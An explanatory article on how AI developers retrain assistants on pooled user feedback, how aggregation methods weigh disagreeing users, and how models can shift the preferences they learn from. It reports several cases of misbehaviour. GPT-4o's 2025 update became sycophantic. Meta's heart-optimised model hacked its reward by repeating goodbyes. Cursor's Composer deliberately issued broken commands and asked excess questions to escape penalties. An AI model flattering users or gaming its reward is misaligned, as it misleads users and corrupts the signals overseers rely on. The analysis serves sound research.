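# Pooled feedback and performative power: how retraining on many users' signals can steer a whole population

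## How do signals from millions of users end up in one model?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. These programs generate text, and their behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the model, first on very large collections of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers. After release, many developers also collect users' ratings, their choices between answers, and their conversations, and train on those too. *Pooled feedback* is this kind of data, combined from many users into one training set for one model.

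A developer that pools feedback trains one model on ratings from perhaps millions of users, so a single rating hardly changes the weights, but every user gets the resulting model. If using the model changes what people want from it, the change can happen across the whole population at once, and the next batch of ratings will come from people who have already changed. This loop mainly affects the *preference distribution*, which is how preferences vary across a user population, including their average, their spread and the preferences of minorities. Two populations can like flattery equally on average even if one is lukewarm throughout and the other is split between people who love it and people who can't stand it. In each *retraining round*, the developer deploys a model, collects data from its users and trains the next model on that data. For example, the developer of a coding tool completes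 one round by collecting accepted and rejected suggestions in the morning and shipping a new model trained on them in the afternoon.

### One thumbs-down, step by step

Suppose someone shows ChatGPT a weak business plan, receives praise for it and presses thumbs-down. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, that rating allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. OpenAI then takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, removes the link between a rating and the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the person's other conversations, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* After these steps, the training data consists of text with ratings attached.

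The most detailed public account of the following steps comes from Meta, where Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, worked with the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in the Meta AI chatbot. Each of their training examples consists of up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the model's response, and a label *s* that equals 1 if the response received a heart and 0 if it did not. The identity of the user is not part of the example. On a million such examples they trained a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which answers people will like. For each response it outputs a probability *p* of a heart, and training adjusts it so as to minimise the average, over all examples, of

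−[*s* log *p* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*)].

This penalty is large when the model assigns a low probability to a heart and the user gives one, or assigns a high probability and the user doesn't. In an average over a million examples, each label has a millionth of the weight. The lone thumbs-down on the business plan would likewise affect the model only in combination with similar ratings of similar answers. Where users disagree, *p* moves towards the proportion who approved.

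Training then uses the reward model's scores in place of users' own judgments. In the reinforcement learning that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, the company gives the language model a prompt, scores its responses with several reward signals, and changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Conversations can also be used in training more directly. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), human reviewers pick out poor responses and suggest better ones, which the company uses to improve its models. Once a candidate model passes its tests, its weights replace the old ones for all users, including those who pressed thumbs-down.

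A recommender system, the kind of program that picks videos or posts, treats a click quite differently. Han and colleagues point to Facebook's recommendation model, which has very large tables of learned numbers for features of users and items. In a common design, each user *i* has a vector *u*ᵢ and each item *j* a vector *v*ⱼ, and the predicted interest depends on both. A click changes *u*ᵢ, so the same person's next recommendations change while other people's barely do. That is a tight loop around one individual. An assistant with shared weights θ has no *u*ᵢ: its answer depends on θ and on the text in front of it. (Memory features, which insert notes about the user into that text, bring back some of the separate state.)

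### Signals that train and signals that select

Users give explicit ratings on purpose, using thumbs or hearts. In a side-by-side choice, the user sees two answers and picks one. Implicit signals are by-products of use, such as copying an answer, retrying a prompt, or leaving. Han and colleagues mention whether the user continues the conversation, the tone of the next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. Any of these signals can change the model's weights if the developer turns it into a reward or a training example, but the developer can also keep it only as a statistic.

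In an A/B test, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and uses their aggregate ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns to decide whether to release it. The test doesn't change the model's weights, but repeated selection can still have much of the effect of training, only more coarsely. OpenAI builds each update from many small adjustments that it has tested independently. If a company keeps the adjustments users respond well to, it will, over several updates, arrive at models that score well with users, even if it never trains on their ratings.

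At Meta the same reward model served both purposes. Han and colleagues used it to score ten successive versions of their chat model on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. The researchers concluded that Meta could use the score, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, to block the release of a model that would lower the rate of hearts. But ten models is a small sample, and Meta had not optimised any of them for hearts. The score may become less reliable once models are trained to raise it.

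### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two post-mortems. The new version was sycophantic: besides flattering users, it validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI watched early usage for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the behaviour fell short. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

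In its first post-mortem, OpenAI attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, dated 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ways to incorporate user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

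The tests before release did not stop the update. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the launch process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test results than to the testers' impressions, and later said this was a mistake. Users' immediate reactions had entered the process twice, first as a reward during training and then as evidence for releasing the update. If people enjoy agreement in the moment, both the reward and the A/B test will favour it, so the A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy caused by the reward.

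OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results are good, to add sycophancy tests, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also promised more personalization, reasoning that "a single default can't capture every preference."

It is unknown how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs reward. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish the weight of the new signal or a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without it. The episode documents users' influence on the model, but OpenAI did not report whether a few days with the flattering model changed the users in turn.

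### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues ran the comparison missing from the GPT-4o case. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on the heart-predicting reward model. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, were based on expert annotators' judgments and had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

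| Version | Weight on hearts | Responses receiving a heart | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0.100% | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 0.110% | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 0.128% | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version earned 28 more hearts per 100,000 responses, a statistically strong result. The moderate version's result (p = 0.034) is less certain than it looks, because the calculation treats every prompt as an independent trial, but the experiment randomised users, and one user may send many prompts. Reactions from the same person tend to be similar, which makes the true uncertainty larger.

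The researchers also read the responses and found that the optimised versions were more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, at nearly the same length. People often give a heart when they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Training picked up this correlation, and in some conversations the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn. This is *reward hacking*, behaviour that raises the score without the improvement the score is supposed to track.

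The signal came from rather few people. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, mostly in conversations about personal writing, recommendations or a bond with the AI. To get enough positive cases, the researchers raised the share of hearts in the training set to 10%, which multiplies the odds of a heart against no heart by about 110. When someone read an answer and did nothing, the researchers recorded a 0. So the optimised versions reflected, for all users, the taste of people who give hearts, in the situations where they give them. Hearts accordingly increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model also sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals, since people seldom reward a refusal. A filter for such cases helped only marginally, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to correct the problem.

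None of this shows that anyone's preferences changed, because people whose tastes stay the same will give more hearts to answers that suit those tastes better.

### Retraining within hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has shortened the retraining round from months to hours. Its Tab feature predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains the reward with a simplified version in which a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, so training favours showing it only when *p* exceeds 25%. No separate reward model is needed. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step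 took one and a half to two hours. According to the article, most other providers trained on static datasets or used paid labellers, and released a new model every few months.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If these are relative changes over the same number of requests, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The acceptance rate went up mainly because the model stopped showing weak suggestions, so the data would have looked very different after the update even if the programmers had not changed.

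In March 2026 Cursor reported that it had extended the method to Composer, its model for larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version and deploys it. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

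Reward hacking appeared in Composer too. Cursor at first discarded every example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, since discarded examples carried no penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it didn't write couldn't earn a bad score. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks harder to sustain because real users have work to finish, and their reactions expose a model that only appears to do well. The argument has some force in programming, where users delete code that doesn't work, but Cursor's staff caught the excess questions through monitoring and then rewrote the reward. The argument is weaker when someone asks for an opinion on a business plan, because there is no failing program to show that a pleasant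 answer is wrong.

### Whose conversations go in

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the privacy policies of six leading US developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default, with some keeping the data indefinitely. In September 2026, Barrett (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots still used consumer conversations for training unless the user objected. Three large providers had the following rules in the second half of 2026.

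| Provider | Ordinary consumer chats | What a rating brings in | Outside the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May go into training unless the user opts out | The whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Temporary Chats; business and API data by default |
| Anthropic | Go into training if the user allows it | The whole conversation, stored for up to five years | Incognito chats |
| Google | Go into training while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | With the setting off, the last 24 hours of chats, kept for up to three years | Temporary chats |

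Anthropic may also use conversations that its systems flag for safety review, for instance to train the models that enforce its rules. When it changed its consumer terms, Anthropic announced that it would keep chats for five years if the user permits training and for 30 days otherwise. In September 2026, a disclosure by OpenAI showed that training systems do hold consumer data. The company's AI agents had sent data from internal training and testing systems to outside websites, including 53 images from ChatGPT users who had not opted out (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*).

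The pool is therefore a skewed sample of the people affected by the model trained on it. Business customers are mostly absent from OpenAI's pool, as are private users who opt out and never rate anything. People who press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons have a disproportionate influence on it.

These rules set out what a company may do with a conversation, but companies disclose little about what they actually do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not state in the rules how many ratings enter a training run, which implicit signals become rewards, how much weight users' reactions get relative to other rewards, or how long a conversation takes to reach a released model. In ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), Jennifer King of Stanford University, who led the 2025 study, described "very little transparency" about what companies remove from the data and how they clean them. Without those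 figures, nobody outside a company can work out how far pooled feedback has shaped a given assistant.

### When a model changes its own data

Ordinary machine learning assumes that a model does not affect the source of its data, but this assumption often fails in social settings. When a model is repeatedly retrained, *performativity* is the deployed model's effect on the data its developer later uses to train or judge it. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes the economy it is about. In one of their modern examples, a forecast of light traffic on a road attracts drivers and so undermines itself. In another, a video is displayed prominently because someone is predicted to like it, which makes that person more likely to watch it and so helps make the prediction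 true.

The *distribution map* D(θ) is a function that gives the distribution of data that arises once a model with parameters θ is in use. For a navigation app, D(θ) describes the traffic that occurs when drivers follow the app's forecasts. For an assistant, it describes the prompts, conversations and ratings that users produce when they talk to that model. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, there is no performativity and the ordinary theory applies.

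D(θ) describes what people do, not what they prefer. It can shift because the same people react to different answers, as with Cursor's suggestions and probably Meta's hearts, because some users leave and others arrive, or because users come to want something else. Only in the last case has the model changed anyone's preferences. The basic version of the theory also assumes that deploying the same model always yields the same data, whatever came before. This is a considerable simplification because people form habits, and researchers have since extended the framework to drop the assumption.

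A *performatively stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data it induces. If Risk(θ, D) is the average error of model θ on data D, then θ* is stable when no other θ has a lower Risk(θ, D(θ*)), where D(θ*) is the data that θ* induces. For example, suppose the delay on a road is 30 − *f*/2 minutes when a traffic app forecasts a delay of *f* minutes. A forecast of 10 attracts drivers and produces a delay of 25. If the app then forecasts 25, the delay falls to 17.5, and a forecast of 17.5 raises it to 21.25. With further rounds, the forecast and the delay both approach 20, where they agree. Retraining does not always converge like this. Whether it does depends on how strongly the data respond to the model.

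A model's agreement with its data is limited evidence that the model is a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data that arrive do not contradict the model, even though a different model might do better on the different data it would bring about. An assistant could reach such a point if users got used to its cheerful tone and then rated that tone above any other. Retraining would produce the same assistant again, and the ratings would not show that users had once been content with a drier one.

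It is harder to show that a model has caused a shift than to show that the data have shifted. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) analysed English prompts from April 2023 to May 2024 in WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI models. They scored how similar sets of prompts were, with values near 0 indicating a large difference. Prompts from earlier and later periods scored 0.54 on average, and prompts from different regions scored 0.05. Small language models trained on data from one period, region or group of users and tested on another lost an average of 73% of comparisons with a model trained on data from the test setting.

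The prompts clearly changed, but new tasks, new users and new models all arrived in the same months. The regional figure suggests that a change in who uses a service could produce a large shift by itself. D(θ) refers only to the part of the shift that comes from the model. To see that part, a provider has to give different models to comparable groups of users at the same time and track what each group does long enough for habits to form.

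## What does a model learn from users who disagree?

A round of retraining can pass on a difference between users only if the fitted reward model still reflects it. More ratings make it easier to estimate a preference that users share, but when users disagree, one set of scores has to represent several different preferences.

For side-by-side choices, developers commonly fit the scores with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score *s* and takes the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B to be

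σ(*s*(A) − *s*(B)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73.1%, and a lead of 3 gives 95.3%. After that the curve is nearly flat, so doubling the lead from 3 to 6 adds less than five percentage points.

### One score for two tastes

Suppose A is a blunt answer and B a careful one. Of all users, 70% favour A by 1 unit and 30% favour B by 3 units, and each person chooses as the formula predicts from their own scores. A's supporters then choose A 73.1% of the time, and B's supporters choose it 4.7% of the time. A's share of all choices is

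0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526.

A reward model with one score per answer matches this share when *s*(A) − *s*(B) = ln(0.526/0.474) ≈ 0.10. A therefore ranks first, and training makes blunt answers more common. But A's average utility (how much people value it, on average) is 0.2 lower than B's, since 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2.

No user in the example prefers A by 0.10. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes scores fitted this way as the utilities of a "mythical" representative user. The minority loses because its members can do no more than choose B every time, however strongly they prefer it. Even if they favoured B by 300 units, A would still win with a share of 0.512.

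Whether B is the better answer also depends on whether a unit means as much to one person as to another. Choices show only how consistent people are. Someone who picks B 95% of the time may care a great deal or may have a mild but stable preference. Most of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that people with equally strong preferences choose equally consistently.

### Training as a Borda count

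Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens with any number of answers. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a rating but is not an input to the reward model, such as the identity of the rater. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by their *Borda count*. For an answer *a*, this is its average chance of winning against the alternatives:

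BC(*a*) = (1/*m*) Σ *p*(*a*, *b*),

where *m* is the number of answers, the sum runs over the alternatives *b*, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of comparisons between *a* and *b* that *a* wins. The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, the wins that the scores predict for each answer add up to the wins it actually received, so an answer with more wins gets a higher score. The name comes from a voting rule in which each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower.

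Their hypothetical case is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. After training on their feedback, the chatbot mentions the grant less often, which benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money.

Disagreement does not always cause this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility when people's deviations from the average behave like the same random noise for every answer, under mild conditions on the noise. The two rankings can differ when disagreement is concentrated on particular answers, as with the grant. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a Borda count can also fail to select an option that beats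 every other option head-to-head.

Training can also favor an answer that few people love. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third have the reverse preferences, and the last third value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Average utility is 1.33 for long and for short summaries but only 1 for medium ones. Yet the medium summary ranks first, because it beats each of the others in (0.731 + 0.047 + 0.731)/3 = 50.3% of comparisons. The paper analyzes direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the ranking follows the same Borda count.

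The ranking also depends on which answers people compare. Shirali and colleagues estimated the preferences of political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys, treating the response options as competing answers. For 306 questions, they could change the Borda ranking by changing how often each option appeared in comparisons, and in 136 of them the winner changed. The study used survey options rather than chatbot replies, but retraining can also change the comparisons, because a new model produces new answers. The next round can therefore yield a different ranking even if every user's preferences stay the same.

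### How far the result can fall from average welfare

*Distortion* measures the possible loss. Gölz and colleagues define it as the highest average utility any model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model a training method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. Utilities range from 0 to 1, and a number β describes how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time.

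If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵝ)/(1 − e⁻ᵝ)

when there are many possible answers. At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so in the worst case users get about 40% of the welfare they could have had, even with unlimited data. The proof imagines a small minority that values one answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the majority slightly prefers all the others. With the right group sizes, every comparison comes out at 50:50, and nothing in the data points to the one valuable answer.

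Alipour and Goyal (2026) proved in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that the Borda count's distortion is at most twice this lower limit, or about 5.1 at β = 5. *Nash learning from human feedback* reaches the lower limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average in head-to-head comparisons.

In practice, developers also usually keep the new model close to a starting model. Gölz and colleagues found that, under this restriction, distortion can grow exponentially with β in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which combines a reward model with reinforcement learning. In their example, nearly all comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The scores fit those comparisons well but fit comparisons among the other answers badly, and those other answers are the only ones the trained model can realistically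 produce.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model tends to give. Without a mismatch, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. This is fairly good news for retraining on live feedback, because the mismatch should be small if a developer starts from the deployed model and trains on ratings of its answers. Old ratings, or ratings of other models, could make it larger. All these bounds are for the worst possible population, so they limit the loss but don't estimate its usual size.

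More data of the same kind would not remove the loss. Shirali and colleagues proved that no method can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. Linking two choices by the same person helps because it shows how much people differ, which allows an approximate correction. To recover the distribution of tastes, people would have to rank at least three answers, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). Anthropic separates ratings from user IDs, which protects users' privacy but also removes the kind of link that the approximate correction needs.

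### Why one person has so little leverage

If *N* people contribute equally, A's pooled share is the average of their individual chances of choosing A:

*p* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_N)/*N*.

Each chance lies between 0 and 1, so if one person changes all their answers, the share moves by at most 1/*N*. With a million contributors, the fitted score difference in the example moves by about four millionths. Siththaranjan and colleagues note raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences, but one person exaggerating among a million has almost no effect. If everyone exaggerated, A's share would rise from 0.526 to 0.70, and training would follow a simple majority vote.

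The relevant *N* is the number of people who rated similar answers to similar questions. On a subject with only twenty raters, one person could move the share by five percentage points.

The result depends much more on the mix of people in the pool. The table keeps both tastes from the example fixed and changes only how many people hold each one.

| A's supporters in the pool | Share of choices won by A | Ranked first | Average utility of A minus B |
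|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.594 | A | +0.20 |
| 70% | 0.526 | A | −0.20 |
| 66% | 0.499 | B | −0.36 |
| 60% | 0.458 | B | −0.60 |

The ranking changes when A's supporters fall below 66.2%. In a population of a million, about 38,000 people would have to change sides. A model that all of them use might cause that shift, though no individual user could.

### Who rates, and how often

Gölz and colleagues assume equal contributions in their distortion results. In practice, a person's weight is their share of the ratings, so the pooled share is the weighted sum *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …, with weights that add up to 1. Someone who supplies 1% of the ratings can move the result by up to one percentage point, however many other users there are. In the 70:30 example, B ranks first if B's supporters rate about a fifth more often than A's. The imbalance in Meta's experiment with hearts was much larger.

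Developers can also change the weights by cleaning the data. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes estimating how attentive each user is and filtering out casual feedback. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes versions of the Bradley-Terry model that give each rater a reliability number γ and multiply score differences by it. This helps against careless clicking, but when all raters share one set of scores, it is hard to tell carelessness from unusual taste. Suppose γ cannot be negative and each person in the 70:30 example rates many times. Because A's supporters choose less consistently, the best fit treats them as random clickers and ranks B first, which reverses the outcome.

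The choice of raters matters even when everyone judges the same material. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), two pools of annotators disagreed substantially about individual items but produced identical rankings of six models. The rankings matched in large part because there were so few models. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would change the ranking with probability 0.86. A reward model is trained on the individual items, so stable leaderboards are weak evidence that the choice of raters made no difference.

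### Who has left

People who stop using a system also stop supplying data to it. Researchers studied this problem well before chatbots were common. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a service that repeatedly trains on its remaining users so as to minimise their average loss, meaning the average error they experience. If λₖ is the expected number of users in group *k* and Rₖ is that group's average loss, the number in the next round is

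λₖ × ν(Rₖ) + *b*ₖ,

where ν is the fraction who stay, which falls as losses rise, and *b*ₖ is the number of newcomers.

In one of their examples, the service gives everyone the same number. One group wants −1 and the other wants +1. Each user's loss, R, is the squared distance between the number they get and the one they want, and a fraction e⁻ᴿ of each group stays. With equal groups, the best number is 0 and both groups leave at the same rate. If the +1 group makes up 55% of users, the best number moves to 0.1, the average of what users want, and 44% of that group stay, against 30% of the other. If the service starts with as many users in total as the balanced service would have, and both groups gain the same number of newcomers, the majority's share rises to about 55.5% in the next round, even though nobody's taste has changed.

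Hashimoto and colleagues also tested text autocompletion with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The workers retyped tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English, then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers put these answers into their model to simulate repeated retraining. The study supports the assumption that poor service drives people away, but the departures were simulated, and the researchers assigned the dialects, which may not have been the workers' own.

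Habit can weaken the effect. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) adds a parameter τ for how strongly people stick to a platform they like regardless of its quality. At τ = 1, quality doesn't affect their choice, so a platform doesn't lose data by serving them badly. At τ = 0, everyone chooses the platform that serves them best, so each platform learns only from people it already serves better than its rivals do.

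### Keeping the disagreement in view

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning*, which keeps one model but gives each answer a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean and a variance, so a wide range can show that raters disagreed. The researchers tested the method on data in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. This drop revealed the mixture, even though the method had no information about which instruction each rater had followed.

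They then scored each answer by the low end of its range. Another version of the method was tested on jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to get round a model's safeguards. It scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 13.4% of these prompts, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%. This caution suits dangerous requests, but it is less attractive for matters of taste because it marks down answers that some users love and others dislike. The method also doesn't identify who disagrees or determine whose view should count for more.

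Hashimoto and colleagues tried to protect the worst-served users with *distributionally robust optimization*, which gives extra weight to people with high losses. It protects any group above a chosen minimum size without labels for group membership. In the autocomplete study, it raised median satisfaction among the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with a slight loss for the other group. But people with high losses may also be saboteurs or sources of bad data, and losses alone may not distinguish them from a neglected minority.

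Shirali and colleagues object to worst-group rules for a different reason. Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores would leave its choices unchanged but could change which group looks worst off. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring everyone's welfare from a common starting point, a model that picks between two answers at random. The developer can then weight each person or group and maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any group. Protecting the worst-off person is a special case of this approach.

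This requires separate estimates of each person's or group's preferences, and someone has to choose the weights. Pooling also weights people, but by how often they happen to rate. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe rules under which nobody gains by lying, such as following one randomly chosen person. The drawback, Alipour and Goyal found, is that the distortion of that rule grows in proportion to the number of options.

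A developer who knows which groups each user belongs to can give different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended Nash learning to do this, with a distortion guarantee that holds for every group at once, even when groups overlap. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training. Average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, against 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. The developer has to name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to during both training and use. Small groups also require a lot of data, because if a group makes up 1% of users, the method needs roughly 100 comparisons from the whole population to get one from that group.

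### Personal instead of pooled preferences

Gârbacea takes the argument further in a June 2026 position paper, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, arguing that a model trained for the average user may suit no real person well. If 60% of annotators want direct answers and 40% want careful qualifications, training favours directness. If annotators also split 60:40 on two other independent preferences, only about 22% of them are in the majority on all three (0.6³ = 0.216). The paper's remedies include adding a small set of weights for each user and putting notes about the user in the prompt.

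Gârbacea says personalization can help minorities without making the service worse for the majority, which is plausible for length and tone. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used choices from Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from anonymous models, to estimate the possible gain. A single model that was told what the user liked won 68% of comparisons, about the same as choosing among ten models. But the winners were determined using an estimated preference model, and the result assumes that people's tastes persist from one prompt to the next. Arena's visitors also choose to take part, so their tastes may not be typical.

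The case for personalization is weaker when an answer affects other people. Gârbacea agrees and proposes *bounded personalization*, in which style may vary but factual accuracy and protections against harm stay the same for everyone. Value-laden topics fall in between and need extra safeguards. Someone still has to decide where the common limits lie, so the aggregation problem remains for some of the most disputed questions.

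Personalization also requires computing power and puts privacy at risk, since a preference profile can reveal a person's politics or health. Gârbacea argues that efficient methods make the computing manageable and that audits and user control can contain the risks, including manipulation. Personalization also removes the 1/*N* limit, because in a model adapted to one person, that person's ratings can carry nearly all the weight. This makes unusual tastes easier to serve but creates a feedback loop around a single user.

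## What is performative power?

*Performative power* measures how much a provider could change its users. It is the largest average change per participant that the provider could cause with any action in a stated set. In the example of blunt and careful answers, the question is whether the provider could get enough people to change sides.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed the measure in *Performative Power* with antitrust regulators in mind, because older tests of market power work poorly for digital platforms. Their main example is a video site, but the definition covers any system that people react to. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, includes chatbots, AI assistants, credit scores and traffic estimates among such systems.

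### The definition

Let *U* be the set of participants and *F* the set of actions open to the provider. For each participant *u*, *z*(*u*) is some piece of data about that person if the provider carries on as before, and *z_f*(*u*) is the same piece of data if the provider takes action *f*. Then

*P* = sup over *f* in *F* of (1/|*U*|) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))],

where the sum runs over all participants. The function dist gives the distance between the two outcomes, and E averages over chance. Each action therefore has an average distance per person, and *P* is the largest of these averages. (With finitely many actions, the supremum, sup, is simply the maximum.)

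Suppose four users want answers with a warmth of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A new system prompt would move only the first user's preference, to 0.3, an average change of 0.025 across the four. A retrained model would move the four preferences to 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, an average change of 0.1. If the provider has no other options, *P* is the larger of these averages, 0.1.

Each person experiences only one of the two outcomes, so researchers have to estimate the difference, for instance by giving different models to randomly chosen groups. They don't have to find the most powerful action, because if any one action moves people by 0.1 on average, *P* is at least 0.1. They also don't need to know what the company is trying to achieve, or whether it moves people on purpose.

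When a user's choices are partly random, their acceptance rate is a better outcome to measure than a single yes-or-no choice. Suppose a user accepts half of all suggestions at random, whichever model is running. Two independent draws differ half the time, so comparing single choices could give a distance of 0.5 for an action that has no effect. The acceptance rate stays at 50% under both models, so the distance is zero. Hardt and colleagues do something similar for rankings, where *z*(*u*) lists the probabilities that a viewer picks each item.

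### Filling in the definition for a chatbot

An analyst must choose the inputs to the formula before *P* can be calculated. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) applied the measure to web search in *An engine not a camera*. They call the measure "a family of definitions" and leave these choices to the investigator. For a chatbot, the choices might look like this.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
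| Population | Everyone who used the assistant in January, including people who later leave |
| Reference | The January model, left unchanged |
| Action set | Releasing any one of five candidate models that passed the company's safety tests |
| Outcome | The warmth a person wants, from 0 to 1, estimated from choices between fixed pairs of answers |
| Distance | The absolute difference between two values |
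| Time horizon | Three months after release |

If the most effective of the five models would move the warmth people want by 0.04 on average, then *P* = 0.04 for this population, outcome and period. Changing the entry in any row could change *P* substantially.

An analyst should fix the population before the provider acts. Otherwise, the analyst could mistake dissatisfied users leaving for a change in the people who stayed. The population can be a group other than the product's users. For a video site, Hardt and colleagues consider both viewers, where the outcome is time spent on a genre such as radical content, and creators, where the outcome is the kind of video they make.

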